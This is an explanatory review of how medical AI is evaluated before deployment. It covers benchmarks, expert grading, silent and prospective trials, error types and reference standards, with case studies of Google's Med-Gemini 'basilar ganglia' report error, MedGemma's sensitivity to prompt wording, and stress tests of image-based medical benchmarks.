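# Evaluating medical AI before deployment: how benchmarks and expert review catch or miss plausible but wrong outputs

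## How a medical AI system is tested before use, and how its output can be wrong

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in clinical material, such as an X-ray, a patient's record or a typed question, and returns something that a clinician or patient may act on. Some systems return a number, such as a patient's probability of developing sepsis. Others return text, such as a draft radiology report, a summary of a hospital stay or an answer about a drug dose. Most of this text comes from large language models, which are programs that learn to continue a text plausibly by training on very large amounts of writing. When these models make mistakes, they tend to produce plausible but wrong output, which reads like competent medical writing but is false, unsupported or dangerously incomplete.

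Radiology is a convenient specialty for studying plausible but wrong outputs because the image stays on file, so anyone who doubts a report can check it against the image. Most other branches of medicine leave less to re-examine, as Brady (2016) notes in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of how often radiologists are wrong and why.

### The usual order of tests

Testing normally starts with a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with a scoring rule. It measures only how often the model gives the answer that someone has already recorded as correct. Benchmarks are easy to rerun, and developers use them to compare models. For systems that write free text, where many wordings could be right, expert grading usually follows. Clinicians score a sample of outputs, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and the developer learns whether specialists would accept the text.

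In a reader study, clinicians who represent the system's intended users interpret the same cases with and without the AI, and investigators measure whether the AI makes them more accurate. The study can also reveal automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

Benchmarks, grading and most reader studies use stored cases. In a silent trial, the system runs on live patients in the hospital where it would be used, but the staff treating them cannot see its output. This tests whether the system stays accurate with the local scanners, records and patients. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random obstructed case above a random unobstructed one, fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance.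 The developers found that the patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live cases.

Silent trials have no agreed method yet. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what turned out to be clinically true. McCradden, who leads a project to write guidance for such trials, wants them to be mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

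In a prospective trial, clinicians see the system's output and act on it, ideally with patients randomly assigned to receive AI-assisted care or not. Investigators learn whether patients do better only at this stage. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, observe that good benchmark performance has rarely led to better patient outcomes or faster work in prospective testing. Regulators then decide whether the evidence supports the specific use the maker claims. According to Fosset and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration also expects monitoring after a product reaches the market and lets makers file a plan for future updates in advance.

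The sequence of tests is a convention and varies with the product. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review about choosing heart-rhythm drugs, sets out six stages: tests on old records, tests at outside hospitals, a silent trial, early use by clinicians, a randomised trial, and surveillance after deployment. It has no stage for experts to grade written output, because the models it discusses predict how a patient will respond to a drug.

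### Five ways for an output to be wrong

The simplest failure is a wrong or nonexistent term. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied errors in reports that radiologists wrote at two hospitals in Yunnan, China. In one example, "calcification spot" became "calcification zhuang". AI models make this kind of error too. Google's paper on its Med-Gemini models referred to the "basilar ganglia", a brain structure that does not exist.

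An output can also name a real finding but get its side or size wrong. Wang and colleagues' examples include a right shinbone fracture reported on the left and 5 mm recorded as 5 cm. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach* lists wrong-side amputation and the removal of a patient's only working kidney among the possible consequences of errors about side. Many errors of degree are harmless. *CRIMSON* (2026), a method for scoring AI-written radiology reports, does not penalise "small" in place of "tiny", but it does penalise "small" in place of "large" because that mistake could change how urgently somebody treats the patient.

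In medical imaging, a hallucination is content that the image or the patient's record does not support. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) cites GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, which reported pleural effusions (fluid around the lung) on normal chest X-rays. Hallucinations are harder to catch when they fit the patient. Someone admitted with heart failure may well have an effusion, so a clinician would have no reason to question a report of one. *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation* notes that models also produce comparisons with earlier reports that do not exist. These are hard to notice too, because "unchanged since the previous examination" is among the most common phrases in radiology.

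An omission is a finding, test or warning that should be in the output but is not. *TransXplainRRG* (2026) records AI-written chest X-ray reports that missed masses and nodules and failed to mention feeding tubes, breathing tubes and catheters. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of MAIRA-X, a report-writing model that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic built. Nine radiologists reviewed reports on 600 patients, with three reviewers to each case, without knowing whether a person or the model had written them. They found an error inside an existing sentence in 12.3% of the AI reports and 11.0% of the human ones. They found at least one omission in 12.7% of the AI reports and 8.0% of the human ones, so omissions accounted for most of the gap between the model and the radiologists.

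The last type is a right answer for a wrong reason. Suppose a model correctly reports a collapsed lung because it detects the chest drain that a surgeon put in to treat it. The model will score well on a benchmark full of treated patients but miss the collapsed lung in an untreated patient, who most needs the diagnosis. The infant kidney model may be an example of this problem. The published account shows only that its performance fell sharply when age, side and image format shifted, and recovered after the correction, but this suggests that its original score depended partly on those features.

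Most existing error lists lack this last type. *ReXErr* (2024), a method for planting realistic errors in reports, describes an earlier scheme of six categories: false findings, missed findings, wrong location, wrong severity, and two kinds of mistake about comparison with previous images. Graders who use such a scheme compare the AI's report with a reference report and mark the differences, so they mark nothing if the two agree.

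### Which errors show in the text

A reader who has only the report can catch the nonsense word, as well as errors of side or size where the report contradicts itself or the number is absurd. Wang and colleagues built their study around errors of this sort, and two senior radiologists labelled the reports without looking at the images. In their scheme, an "omission" is a finding that appears in the descriptive part of the report or in the conclusion, but not in both. A nodule that appears nowhere in the report is therefore not counted.

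Proofreading an AI report works best on errors that look medically implausible. A report that consistently places a right-sided fracture on the left is coherent, so a reader needs the image to spot the error. A radiologist who audited 100 AI reports for *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* had the images and did notice findings on the wrong side. Detecting hallucinated effusions and missed masses also requires the image, while detecting invented comparisons with earlier exams requires the patient's file. If the model reaches the right answer for the wrong reason, the report matches the image, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem. Evaluators have to alter the input and see whether the answer changes as it should, ask the model to point to the finding it named, or test it at a new hospital.

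### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Three rates recur in nearly every study of medical AI, and the Wang study is handy for explaining them. The authors ran Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba, over 95,582 reports to find those with text errors. The two radiologists had found at least one error in 4,431 of the reports, or 4.6%. Working back from the published rates gives approximately these counts:

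| | Report has an error | Report has no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 4,390 | 490 | 4,880 |
| Model does not flag it | 40 | 90,660 | 90,700 |
| Total | 4,430 | 91,150 | 95,580 |

Sensitivity is the share of actual positives, here reports with an error, that the test flags (4,390 of 4,430, or 99%). Specificity is the share of actual negatives, the error-free reports, that it does not flag (90,660 of 91,150, or a little over 99%). Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct (4,390 of 4,880, or 90%). In a diagnostic study, the positives would be patients with the disease, and the arithmetic is the same.

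Positive predictive value depends on how common the errors are. At a hospital where errors are ten times rarer, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would find about 440 real errors and raise about 510 false alarms, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Rounding the specificity also matters. If it had been exactly 99.0% at the Kunming hospital, the model would have raised about 910 false alarms instead of 490, and its predictive value would have been 83%. Researchers often enrich their test sets with abnormal cases to save time, and a predictive value from such a set will be higher than a clinic should expect.

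The whole table also depends on two radiologists' judgments of which reports contained an error. Before they conferred, they did not fully agree, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### The reference standard and its errors

A study's reference standard is the answer it treats as correct. In radiology, this usually comes from other radiologists, whose errors have been measured since the 1940s. Brady cites an error rate of 3–5% of studies in day-to-day work and about 30% on retrospective review. The rates differ partly because everyday work includes many normal scans, while retrospective reviews often start from patients who turned out to be ill. In one such review of earlier chest X-rays from people later diagnosed with lung cancer, radiologists had failed to report a visible lesion in 40% of cases. Hindsight inflates the figures further.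 When reviewers went back to the earlier mammograms of women with breast cancer, they found signs of it in 41% when reading blind and in 75% when they knew what had come later.

Radiologists also disagree with their own earlier reports. In a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital that Brady describes, three experienced abdominal radiologists reread 60 CT scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. Both rates are high, though 60 scans are too few to conclude much from the difference between them.

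Newer studies give a similar spread:

- *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* covers 993 urgent CT and MRI scans. Consultants disagreed with the trainee's report in 14.5%, and in 5.6% the difference was enough to alter treatment.
- Crone, VanZant and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams*, compared two readings of 301 scans from injured patients whom other hospitals had transferred to a trauma centre. The readings differed in 24.9% of scans, and in 8.6% the difference changed the patient's care.
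- *Analysis of “visible in retrospect” to monitor false-negative findings in radiological reports* puts recorded misses at only 0.71 per 100 examinations, across 135,251 of them. A count like this can include only the misses that somebody later noticed and wrote down.

The measured rate of human error clearly depends on how cases are reviewed. Crone and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which second readers found major discrepancies in 12.1% of cases when they could not see the first report, and in 2.0% when they could. There is no single human error rate to compare an AI system with, and a claim that a model "matches radiologists" depends a good deal on which of these figures its makers had in mind.

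Human error also affects how AI is scored. According to Brady, 60–80% of radiologists' errors are perceptual, meaning that the radiologist never saw the abnormality, so a reference report will have omissions too. *CRIMSON* counts any abnormality that is in the AI's report but not in the reference as a false finding. If the model finds a nodule that the radiologist missed, it is penalized for a hallucination. If both miss the nodule, the score shows no error.

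The common remedy for unreliable reference answers is to ask more people. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings, first alone and then in two panels of three that discussed their disagreements online. Majority vote gave more reproducible answers than single readers did for every finding, and discussion improved reproducibility further for some findings. Reproducible answers can still be wrong, since three people can miss the same faint nodule.

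The choice of reviewers can also change how a model compares with people. In the MAIRA-X study, more than 80% of the errors were noticed by only one of the three reviewers. For one human-written report of a partly collapsed lung, a reviewer thought it had missed signs of a tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air presses on the heart, while the other two would have changed nothing. Sharma and colleagues then had the three most senior radiologists re-examine every report that anyone had marked as containing a critical error. The share of reports with a critical error fell from 4.7% to 3.1% for the AI and from 3.0% to 1.2% for the humans, so the AI's rate rose from about one and a half times the human rate to about two and a half times. Because the senior radiologists re-examined only marked reports, they could dismiss errors but could not add any that all three reviewers had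 missed.

The panel that sets the correct answers should at least be independent of the system being tested. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* studied commercial software for cat and dog X-rays. A commentary on the study objects that it set the correct answers by majority opinion and gave the software a vote.

Some conditions can be confirmed with stronger evidence than expert opinion, but this evidence has its own problems. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* uses CT to establish what was in the chest, because CT shows far more than a plain X-ray. But a nodule confirmed by CT may be invisible on the X-ray, and it seems unfair to mark a model down for missing it. Radiologists therefore had to judge whether each abnormality was visible, so the standard still depended partly on opinion. In breast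 screening, the evidence is whether cancer is diagnosed during follow-up. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* compares follow-up periods of 12, 24, 36 and 48 months for deciding whether a woman had cancer or was healthy. A woman whose cancer is diagnosed in month 30 counts as healthy under the 24-month rule but as a cancer case under the 36-month rule, even though the mammogram is the same.

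## Case report: the "basilar ganglia" in Google's Med-Gemini paper

In May 2024 Google posted a preprint (a paper made public before journal review) about Med-Gemini, a family of AI models built by further training its general-purpose Gemini models on medical data. One of them, Med-Gemini-3D, writes radiology reports from CT scans. The preprint shows two of the model's head CT reports next to radiologists' reports for the same patients, with one pair labelled correct and the other incorrect. The case labelled correct includes an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" (an infarct is tissue that died because its blood supply failed), but the brain has no structure called the basilar ganglia.

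"Basilar ganglia" combines the names of two real structures. The basal ganglia are clusters of nerve cells deep in both halves of the brain that help with movement, learning and emotion. The basilar artery is a single vessel that carries blood to the brainstem. Doctors typically treat a stroke in one very differently from a stroke in the other, according to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), the news report that brought the case to wide attention.

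This small error in a research paper concerned damage that was already old at the time of the scan. It is worth studying because the AI's text, the grading scheme and Google's corrections are all public, so anyone can trace how the phrase got past each check.

### The AI's report and the radiologist's

Med-Gemini-3D's report describes mild shrinkage of the brain's outer layer, signs of disease in the small blood vessels, and enlarged ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled spaces). It reports the old infarct later, amid a long list of things that are absent. The radiologist's report includes the shrinkage and the small-vessel disease but no old infarct. Google highlighted the infarct in green, which it used for abnormalities that its model had found and the radiologist had missed. Google was therefore presenting the phrase with the nonexistent body part as evidence that the model had outdone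 the radiologist.

The rest of the "correct" report has problems too. It calls the ventricles enlarged, while the radiologist called them normal. Right after mentioning the infarct, it rules out any "infarction". A radiologist would probably take that to mean fresh damage, but as written the two statements conflict. The human report is also inconsistent, describing the shrinkage as moderate in one place and mild in another.

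In the pair that Google labelled incorrect, the model reported thickened linings in the sinuses, which the radiologist had described as clear. It also reported moderate white-matter change where the radiologist had seen mild change. Neither sentence looks odd. A reader without the scan could notice the "basilar ganglia" but would have no reason to doubt the sinus finding.

### Google's corrections

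Bryan Moore, a neurologist who also works on AI, noticed the phrase when he read the paper early on. He flagged it to Google on LinkedIn and contacted the authors directly. By then, Google's blog post about the models, *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), had also used the example as its illustration of a CT report.

The Verge reports that Google changed "basilar" to "basal" in the blog post without telling readers, and left the preprint unchanged. Google Health employees told Moore that the mistake was a typo. Silently fixing a typo in text written by the researchers would have been harmless, but this error was in the model's output, so the fix makes the model look more accurate than it was.

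Moore then criticised the edit in public. Google restored the original word and added a caption, which is still in Corrado and Barral's post. The caption describes "basilar" as "a common mis-transcription of 'basal'" that the model learned from its training data, and says the report's meaning is unchanged. In a LinkedIn comment, Google agreed that it was important to show how the model operates.

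According to *Incident 1164* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the news report appeared on August 4, 2025, fifteen months after the preprint. The preprint still contained the phrase then, with no acknowledgement of the error. Authors can replace a preprint at any time. For example, *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's next family of medical models, had reached a fourth version by April 2026.

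The Med-Gemini paper seems never to have appeared in a journal. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) still cites it as a preprint, and Andrew Sellergren was one of the Med-Gemini paper's three technical leads. This is fairly weak evidence, because reference lists often keep the preprint citation after a paper has come out elsewhere. The Med-Gemini paper has more than 50 authors, medical professionals reviewed it before Google posted it, and the acknowledgements thank two people for reviewing the worked examples, but all of this was Google's own review. Nobody has shown that independent journal referees saw the phrase "basilar ganglia", so the case doesn't show whether they would have caught it.

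The case also provides no evidence about harm to patients. The AI Incident Database entry refers to patients whose care "could be affected", and an automatic classifier labeled the failure "post-deployment". But Google's blog post describes Med-Gemini as research that was not on sale, and the entry records no patient whose treatment changed.

### How one radiologist graded the head CT reports

Google's main evidence about the quality of these reports was a grading exercise on 92 head and neck CT scans, 27 normal and 65 abnormal. One US radiologist viewed each scan, read the AI's report and the original, graded the pair and explained the grade in a comment. The radiologist could look at every series (set of slices) from a scan, while the model was given only the series with the most slices and the patient's history.

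The rubric has six grades. In the published results, A stands for the AI's report and B for the original:

| Grade | Which report captures more | Which would lead to correct care |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | AI's, including key findings | AI's only |
| A1 | AI's | Both |
| C | About the same | Both |
| B1 | Original | Both |
| B2 | Original, including key findings | Original only |
| X | Not compared | Neither |

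The paper counts 53% of the AI reports as clinically acceptable (grades A2, A1, C and B1) and 17% as equal to the original or better (the same grades without B1). The difference is the B1 group, about 36% of the reports or some 33 scans, where the AI's report was worse than the radiologist's but not in a way that would have altered treatment. Those reports might be acceptable to a hospital that cares only about the next treatment decision, but not to one that will compare them with next year's scans.

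The B2 reports would have misdirected care. According to the grader's comments, roughly half of them missed findings and the rest contained hallucinated ones, such as cysts and subdural haematomas (collections of blood between the brain and the skull).

The results for normal scans are the most worrying in the paper. Only 45% of the AI reports on normal scans would have led to correct care, compared with 57% on abnormal ones. About 15 of the 27 reports on normal scans would therefore have led to incorrect care. A normal scan has no abnormality to miss, so nearly all of those reports must have contained an invented finding. The sample is small and only one person graded it, but the error rate is high enough to rule out clinical use even if the estimate is imprecise.

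Google's authors disclosed all of this. They printed both summary figures, described the invented bleeds, showed a failed example beside the successful one, and wrote that the results are not yet good enough for clinical use. In publicizing the work, Corrado and Barral report that "more than half" of the CT reports would lead to the same care recommendations as a radiologist's and call for further validation, but they leave out the 17%.

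None of the six grades concerns vocabulary. If the "basilar ganglia" report was among the 92, its grade would have depended on whether the infarct was really there and whether the original report had missed it. A grader who agreed with Google on both points and found nothing else worse than in the original would have had to choose A1 or A2, and could have noted the wrong word only in the free-text comment. An automatic comparison with the original report would have marked the infarct as a false finding even if the model had correctly written "basal ganglia".

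### Typo, learned error or hallucination

Google has described the error in several ways. Its employees called it a "typo" in messages to Moore, and the company called it a "misspelling" in a LinkedIn comment. Its spokesperson Jason Freidenfelds told The Verge that the system had spotted a missed pathology but used an incorrect term. The error wasn't a typo in the ordinary sense, because Google has confirmed that it was in the model's output. Google gives a more serious explanation in the blog caption, where it claims that the model picked up the error from human reports and that the error doesn't change the meaning.

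The training data make the first claim plausible. Google trained its CT model on 657,719 CT examples paired with radiologists' free-text reports. The authors present this as an advantage because they don't have to pay experts to label each scan. But a model trained this way also learns the reports' mistakes.

The model also appears to copy stock phrases. Two long sentences in its report match word for word the radiologist's report for the same patient, which the model never saw. One of them is "no bleed, mass effect, midline shift or abnormal intracranial fluid is seen". Both sentences are presumably standard wording at the clinics that supplied the data, and a model that reproduces standard wording could also reproduce errors that are common in those clinics' reports.

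Google's term "mis-transcription" suggests that the error came from dictation. Radiologists dictate many of their reports, and speech-recognition software could easily confuse "basal" and "basilar", which sound similar and both belong in a report about the brain. But the caption doesn't include figures for how often this happens or how many training reports contain "basilar ganglia".

That count matters because a language model tends to produce likely continuations. If one training report in a thousand had the error, it would have appeared more than 600 times in the training data, but "basal ganglia" would presumably have appeared far more often, so the model should usually produce the correct phrase. For Google's account to hold, either the mistake must be common, as the caption claims, or this output must have been an unlikely sample.

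The model could also have produced "basilar ganglia" by starting on "basilar artery", a normal phrase in head CT reports, and continuing with "ganglia". Or "basilar" could have come from chest X-ray reports, where it refers to the base of the lung. Google built the CT model from one it had trained on more than two million chest X-ray examples. A radiologist's chest report elsewhere in the same paper contains the phrase "left basilar atelectasis", meaning partial collapse at the bottom of the left lung. The training data probably included "left basilar" many times, which could have made the model more likely to write "basilar" after "left".

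These are guesses, and the output alone isn't enough to choose between them. Google could test its own explanation by searching the training reports for the phrase and by running the model on other scans with damage in the basal ganglia to see how often the error recurs.

The claim that the meaning is unchanged is reasonable for specialist readers. "Ganglia" can only refer to the nerve cells, "left" fits a paired structure but not a single artery, and "old" means that nobody needs to choose an emergency stroke treatment. The claim is weaker for readers who know less anatomy, and for software. A program that searches records for "basal ganglia" would miss this patient, and one that searches for "basilar" might file the patient under the wrong kind of stroke.

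Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of Providence, a US system with 51 hospitals, told The Verge that the error was "super dangerous" because mistakes in records spread. He described a clinician's note that wrongly recorded a cancer test as negative, and an AI tool that read the note and kept repeating the result. That mistake is more serious than a garbled name, but Med-Gemini's error may have spread in the same way. Google's defence is that the model learned "basilar ganglia" from dictation errors. I don't think this is reassuring, because it would mean that Med-Gemini copied a human mistake from old records into a new one, as Shah fears.

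Michael Pencina, the chief data scientist at Duke Health, told the same reporter that he was "much more likely to believe" the error was a hallucination than a typo. He added that its consequences matter more than what the error is called, and that riskier and more autonomous uses need stronger evidence. His own centre, Duke AI Health, was a little more cautious in its notice of the interview, *AI Health Director Pencina Interviewed for Article on Medical AI Hallucination*, which says the model "may have hallucinated" the structure. Jonathan Chen, who directs medical education in AI at Stanford's medical school, thought it might be a typo or a meaningful difference, and worried more about how credible such a phrase sounds.

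Part of this dispute is about the word "hallucination". If it means content that the input does not support, the finding and its name have to be judged separately. Google says the infarct is visible on the scan, and none of the doctors in the news report disputes this. On that basis, the finding is real and only its name is wrong. If the infarct were not there, the whole phrase would be a hallucination, and correcting "basilar" to "basal" would only make the error harder to notice.

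### Why nobody caught it

Google did not directly answer when The Verge asked how the phrase had gone unnoticed. The rubric gave graders no reason to look for wrong terms. Anyone can check that part of the explanation, but the rest is inference.

Reviewers read other examples in the paper closely, so carelessness alone is not a good explanation for missing "basilar ganglia". A radiologist who checked the chest X-ray reports objected to the phrase "increased ap diameter", meaning a chest that is deep from front to back. Doctors usually judge that from a side view, and the model had only a front view, so the paper labels the phrase a hallucination. That error is much subtler than a nonexistent body part. In a sample conversation about a skin lesion, a clinician wanted "the most common cause" changed to "a common cause". The head CT examples have no comparable comments on wording.

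The number of authors may also overstate how many people were in a position to notice the error. The paper covers chest X-rays, pathology slides, eye and skin images and genetic risk scores as well as CT. Its contributions list has four people under CT and five under clinical work, with a note that many authors helped in more than one area. A geneticist among the 50 authors would have had little reason to proofread a head CT report, and might not have known the difference between "basal" and "basilar".

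Google chose the example to show a success, and the green highlighting directed readers' attention to whether the radiologist's report mentioned the infarct. It did not, so the example passed the comparison it was meant to illustrate.

The word itself probably also made the error easier to miss. People who read quickly tend to recognise familiar words by their general shape and context, and radiologists see "basilar" all the time. An expert who expects "basal ganglia" may well read "basal ganglia" without noticing the wrong word. If so, expertise would make this kind of error harder to see. Software that checks anatomical terms against a standard list would flag the phrase, but it would miss the invented sinus thickening in the other report.

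### MedGemma and reworded questions

In 2025 Google released MedGemma, a set of smaller medical models that developers can download and adapt. Judy Gichoya, a radiology researcher at Emory University, found that its reading of an X-ray could depend on how she phrased the question. In an example she gave to The Verge, she showed it an X-ray of a patient with a rib problem, stated the patient's age and gender, and asked what it saw. It identified the problem. When she repeated the question with the same image but left out the age and gender, its output described "a normal adult chest".

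Her other example was an X-ray with gas under the diaphragm, which can mean the bowel has a hole. MedGemma got this right the first time. After a slight change in the wording, it hallucinated several diagnoses.

Age and gender can reasonably change how likely a diagnosis is, but they don't change what is visible on the ribs. Each wrong answer would also look normal to someone who had asked only once. These are two anecdotes, though, and the news report doesn't include how often Gichoya repeated each question. If the model chose its words with some randomness, repeating the same question might also have produced different answers.

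Google's own documents support her general point. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* acknowledges that changes to prompts "sometimes had a significant effect on benchmark performance". The Med-Gemini preprint presents a version of this effect as a feature. In two chest X-ray examples, the model's report missed emphysema (damaged, over-inflated lungs) or fluid in the lungs. When given the opening words of a sentence, such as "In the lung there is", the model completed the sentence with the missing finding. It may have detected the abnormality but left it out until prompted, or the opening words may have led it to supply a likely abnormality. Distinguishing these explanations would require giving the model the same opening words with an X-ray of a healthy chest.

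Sensitivity to wording also affects how to read the published scores. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) announced MedGemma 1.5 as an update to the first models. Its developers tried prompts by hand on separate data until they found ones that worked well, then ran each test case once with random variation switched off. This is a fair way to compare models, but it measures performance with wording the developers chose, which will differ from what a clinician types.

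Even with selected wording, CT remains difficult for these models. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives an accuracy of 61.1% on Google's internal CT test, which asks whether a given condition is present. Half the cases are yes and half are no, so guessing would score about 50%. The test's answers come from radiologists' reports and count a condition as absent if the report doesn't mention it, so they repeat any omissions in the reports.

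For MedGemma, Google again had an expert judge whether the AI's reports would lead to similar care. According to *MedGemma*, Google Research's launch post for the models, one US radiologist judged that 81% of the smaller model's chest X-ray reports would. This time the study was unblinded, so the radiologist could know which report was the AI's. A wrong name for a real finding could pass this test too, if the radiologist thought the patient would still get the right treatment.

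## Exam-style benchmarks and what happens when the questions are altered

Google's best-known result for Med-Gemini is its score on MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) reported that one model in the family answered 91.1% of the questions correctly. This was a record, 4.6 points above Google's earlier Med-PaLM 2. A different model in the family wrote "basilar ganglia", so the exam result isn't evidence about that model's reports.

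A typical MedQA question describes a patient and offers several options, one of which the answer key marks as correct. A script compares the model's choices with the key, and accuracy is the share that match. Anyone can run the test in an afternoon without hiring a doctor, which explains much of its popularity.

The scoring script checks only which option the model chose. It gives a lucky guess the same credit as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning, and it doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from fatal ones, though some newer benchmarks do score harm and confidence. A model that declines to answer gets no points, while a blind guess on a five-option question gets 0.2 points on average, so this scoring rewards guessing when the model should say that it doesn't know.

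The exam format also makes diagnosis easier. The correct answer is always on the list, and the question usually contains the details needed to find it. In a clinic, someone has to draw up the list first, often before the test results are back. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study that the hospital group led on 21 language models. The models improved at the final diagnosis when they had comprehensive information, but they still did poorly at differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, when information was lacking.

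Much medical work doesn't come with a list of answers to choose from. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) sorts the uses of medical AI into five categories, which include writing clinical notes and communicating with patients. It starts from the premise that near-perfect scores on licensing exams poorly reflect this range.

### The flawed questions in MedQA

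For each exam question, Med-Gemini generated several lines of reasoning, and when it was uncertain, it searched the web and tried again with the results. Google had also trained it on MedQA practice questions with model-generated, step-by-step reasoning. These methods are legitimate, but a hospital that deployed the model without web search shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

Saab and colleagues also asked several clinicians to relabel the exam questions independently, and concluded that 7.4% were unfit for evaluation. Some lacked important information, some had a wrong answer in the key, and others had more than one reasonable interpretation.

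On a 1,000-question exam, Med-Gemini would have matched the key on 911 questions, and 74 questions would be unfit. Its accuracy on the 926 sound questions could then be anywhere from 90.4% (837 correct), if it matched the key on all 74 unfit questions, to 98.4% (911 correct), if it missed all 74. The overall score alone doesn't show where in this range the model falls. The unfit share, 7.4%, is also larger than the 4.6 points that separated Med-Gemini from its predecessor, so rankings of models near the top of MedQA mean rather little.

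Very high scores on such an exam are slightly suspicious. A model that scored 99% would have missed only 10 of the 1,000 questions, so it must have matched the key on at least 64 of the 74 unfit ones. Some of these matches could be legitimate, because a good candidate can still pick the expected answer when a question has two defensible ones. But when the key is wrong, medical knowledge leads a candidate to a different answer.

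### Removing the image

A stress test reruns a benchmark with altered inputs to see what the original score depended on. A team at Microsoft Research devised six stress tests for benchmarks that combine text with medical images. The team posted the work as a preprint in September 2025 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The models in the preprint include GPT-5, three older or smaller OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the questions come from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*.

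The first test removes the image and leaves the text. In the preprint, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 *JAMA* questions, but from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 NEJM questions.

The team also asked clinicians to rate how much reasoning and visual detail each benchmark demands, and the clinicians judged the *JAMA* questions mostly solvable from the text. A good doctor might do nearly as well without the picture. The *JAMA* result therefore mainly shows that a high score on those questions is weak evidence that a model can read images, and it would be unfair to use it to call the model's answers wrong or lucky.

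For the second test, the team hand-picked 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. Many consist only of "What is the diagnosis?" and five options. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

GPT-5 answered 116 questions correctly with the images and 66 without them. Random guessing would average 35 correct answers and fall between about 25 and 45 in 95% of attempts, so the text must have contained information that helped GPT-5 answer.

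GPT-5 answered 116 of the 175 questions correctly with the images and 66 without them. The images helped on at least 50 questions, and perhaps on many more. The exact number depends on how many questions it got right both times, which the totals don't show. If it got all 66 right again with the images, there were 50 questions that it got right only with the images. If it got as few as possible right both times (116 + 66 − 175, or 7 questions), there were 109.

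If GPT-5 truly reads *R* of the 175 images and answers the rest at its text-only rate of 37.7%, then *R* + 0.377 × (175 − *R*) = 116, and *R* is about 80. The usual correction for guessing would use 20% instead of 37.7%, which gives about 101. The assumption is crude, because the images that are easy to read may also be the ones with the most guessable answers. Still, it gives some idea of how far text clues could inflate a score that already looks modest.

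None of these counts shows that the model ignored the image when it had one, because someone who can guess the right disease from a list may also recognise it in a photograph. The original 66.3% correctly counts the answers that matched the key, but it doesn't measure image reading.

GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image (6 of 175 questions). The score was low because the model declined to answer, often politely asking for a description of the picture. A hospital would want this behaviour, but scoring by accuracy ranks it below random guessing.

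### Changing the wrong answers

The third and fourth tests keep the questions but change the answer options. One shuffles the options, and the other replaces one to four of the distractors (the wrong options) with alternatives, leaving the correct answer in place. The table converts the preprint's percentages into numbers of correct answers out of 175. Random guessing would average 35 in every column.

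| Model | Image: original | Image: shuffled | Image: four distractors replaced | No image: original | No image: shuffled | No image: four distractors replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 116 | 124 | 159 | 66 | 56 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 118 | 123 | 162 | 65 | 58 | 30 |
| o3 | 108 | 112 | 156 | 66 | 55 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 103 | 97 | 149 | 59 | 59 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 82 | 147 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

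Shuffling should make no difference to a model that knows the answer. Without the image, three models lost between 7 and 11 correct answers, and the team attributes these losses to shortcuts based on format or position. With the image, four of the five models improved slightly. These changes are small, and the preprint's tables have no margins of error, so they may be partly noise.

Replacing all four distractors had a much larger effect. Without the image, GPT-5 and o3 dropped to exactly chance, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped slightly below it. So the models had been using some clue in the original wrong answers, or in how those answers related to the right one.

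With the image, the same change raised every model's score, and GPT-5 went from 116 to 159. This is good evidence that the models use the image, because the text alone had become useless. Scores probably rose because the replacements were easy to rule out by looking at the image, although the preprint's table describes them as "plausible alternatives". The journal's editors presumably chose distractors that resemble the correct diagnosis, whereas a coarse grasp of the picture is enough to rule out a replacement unrelated to what is visible.

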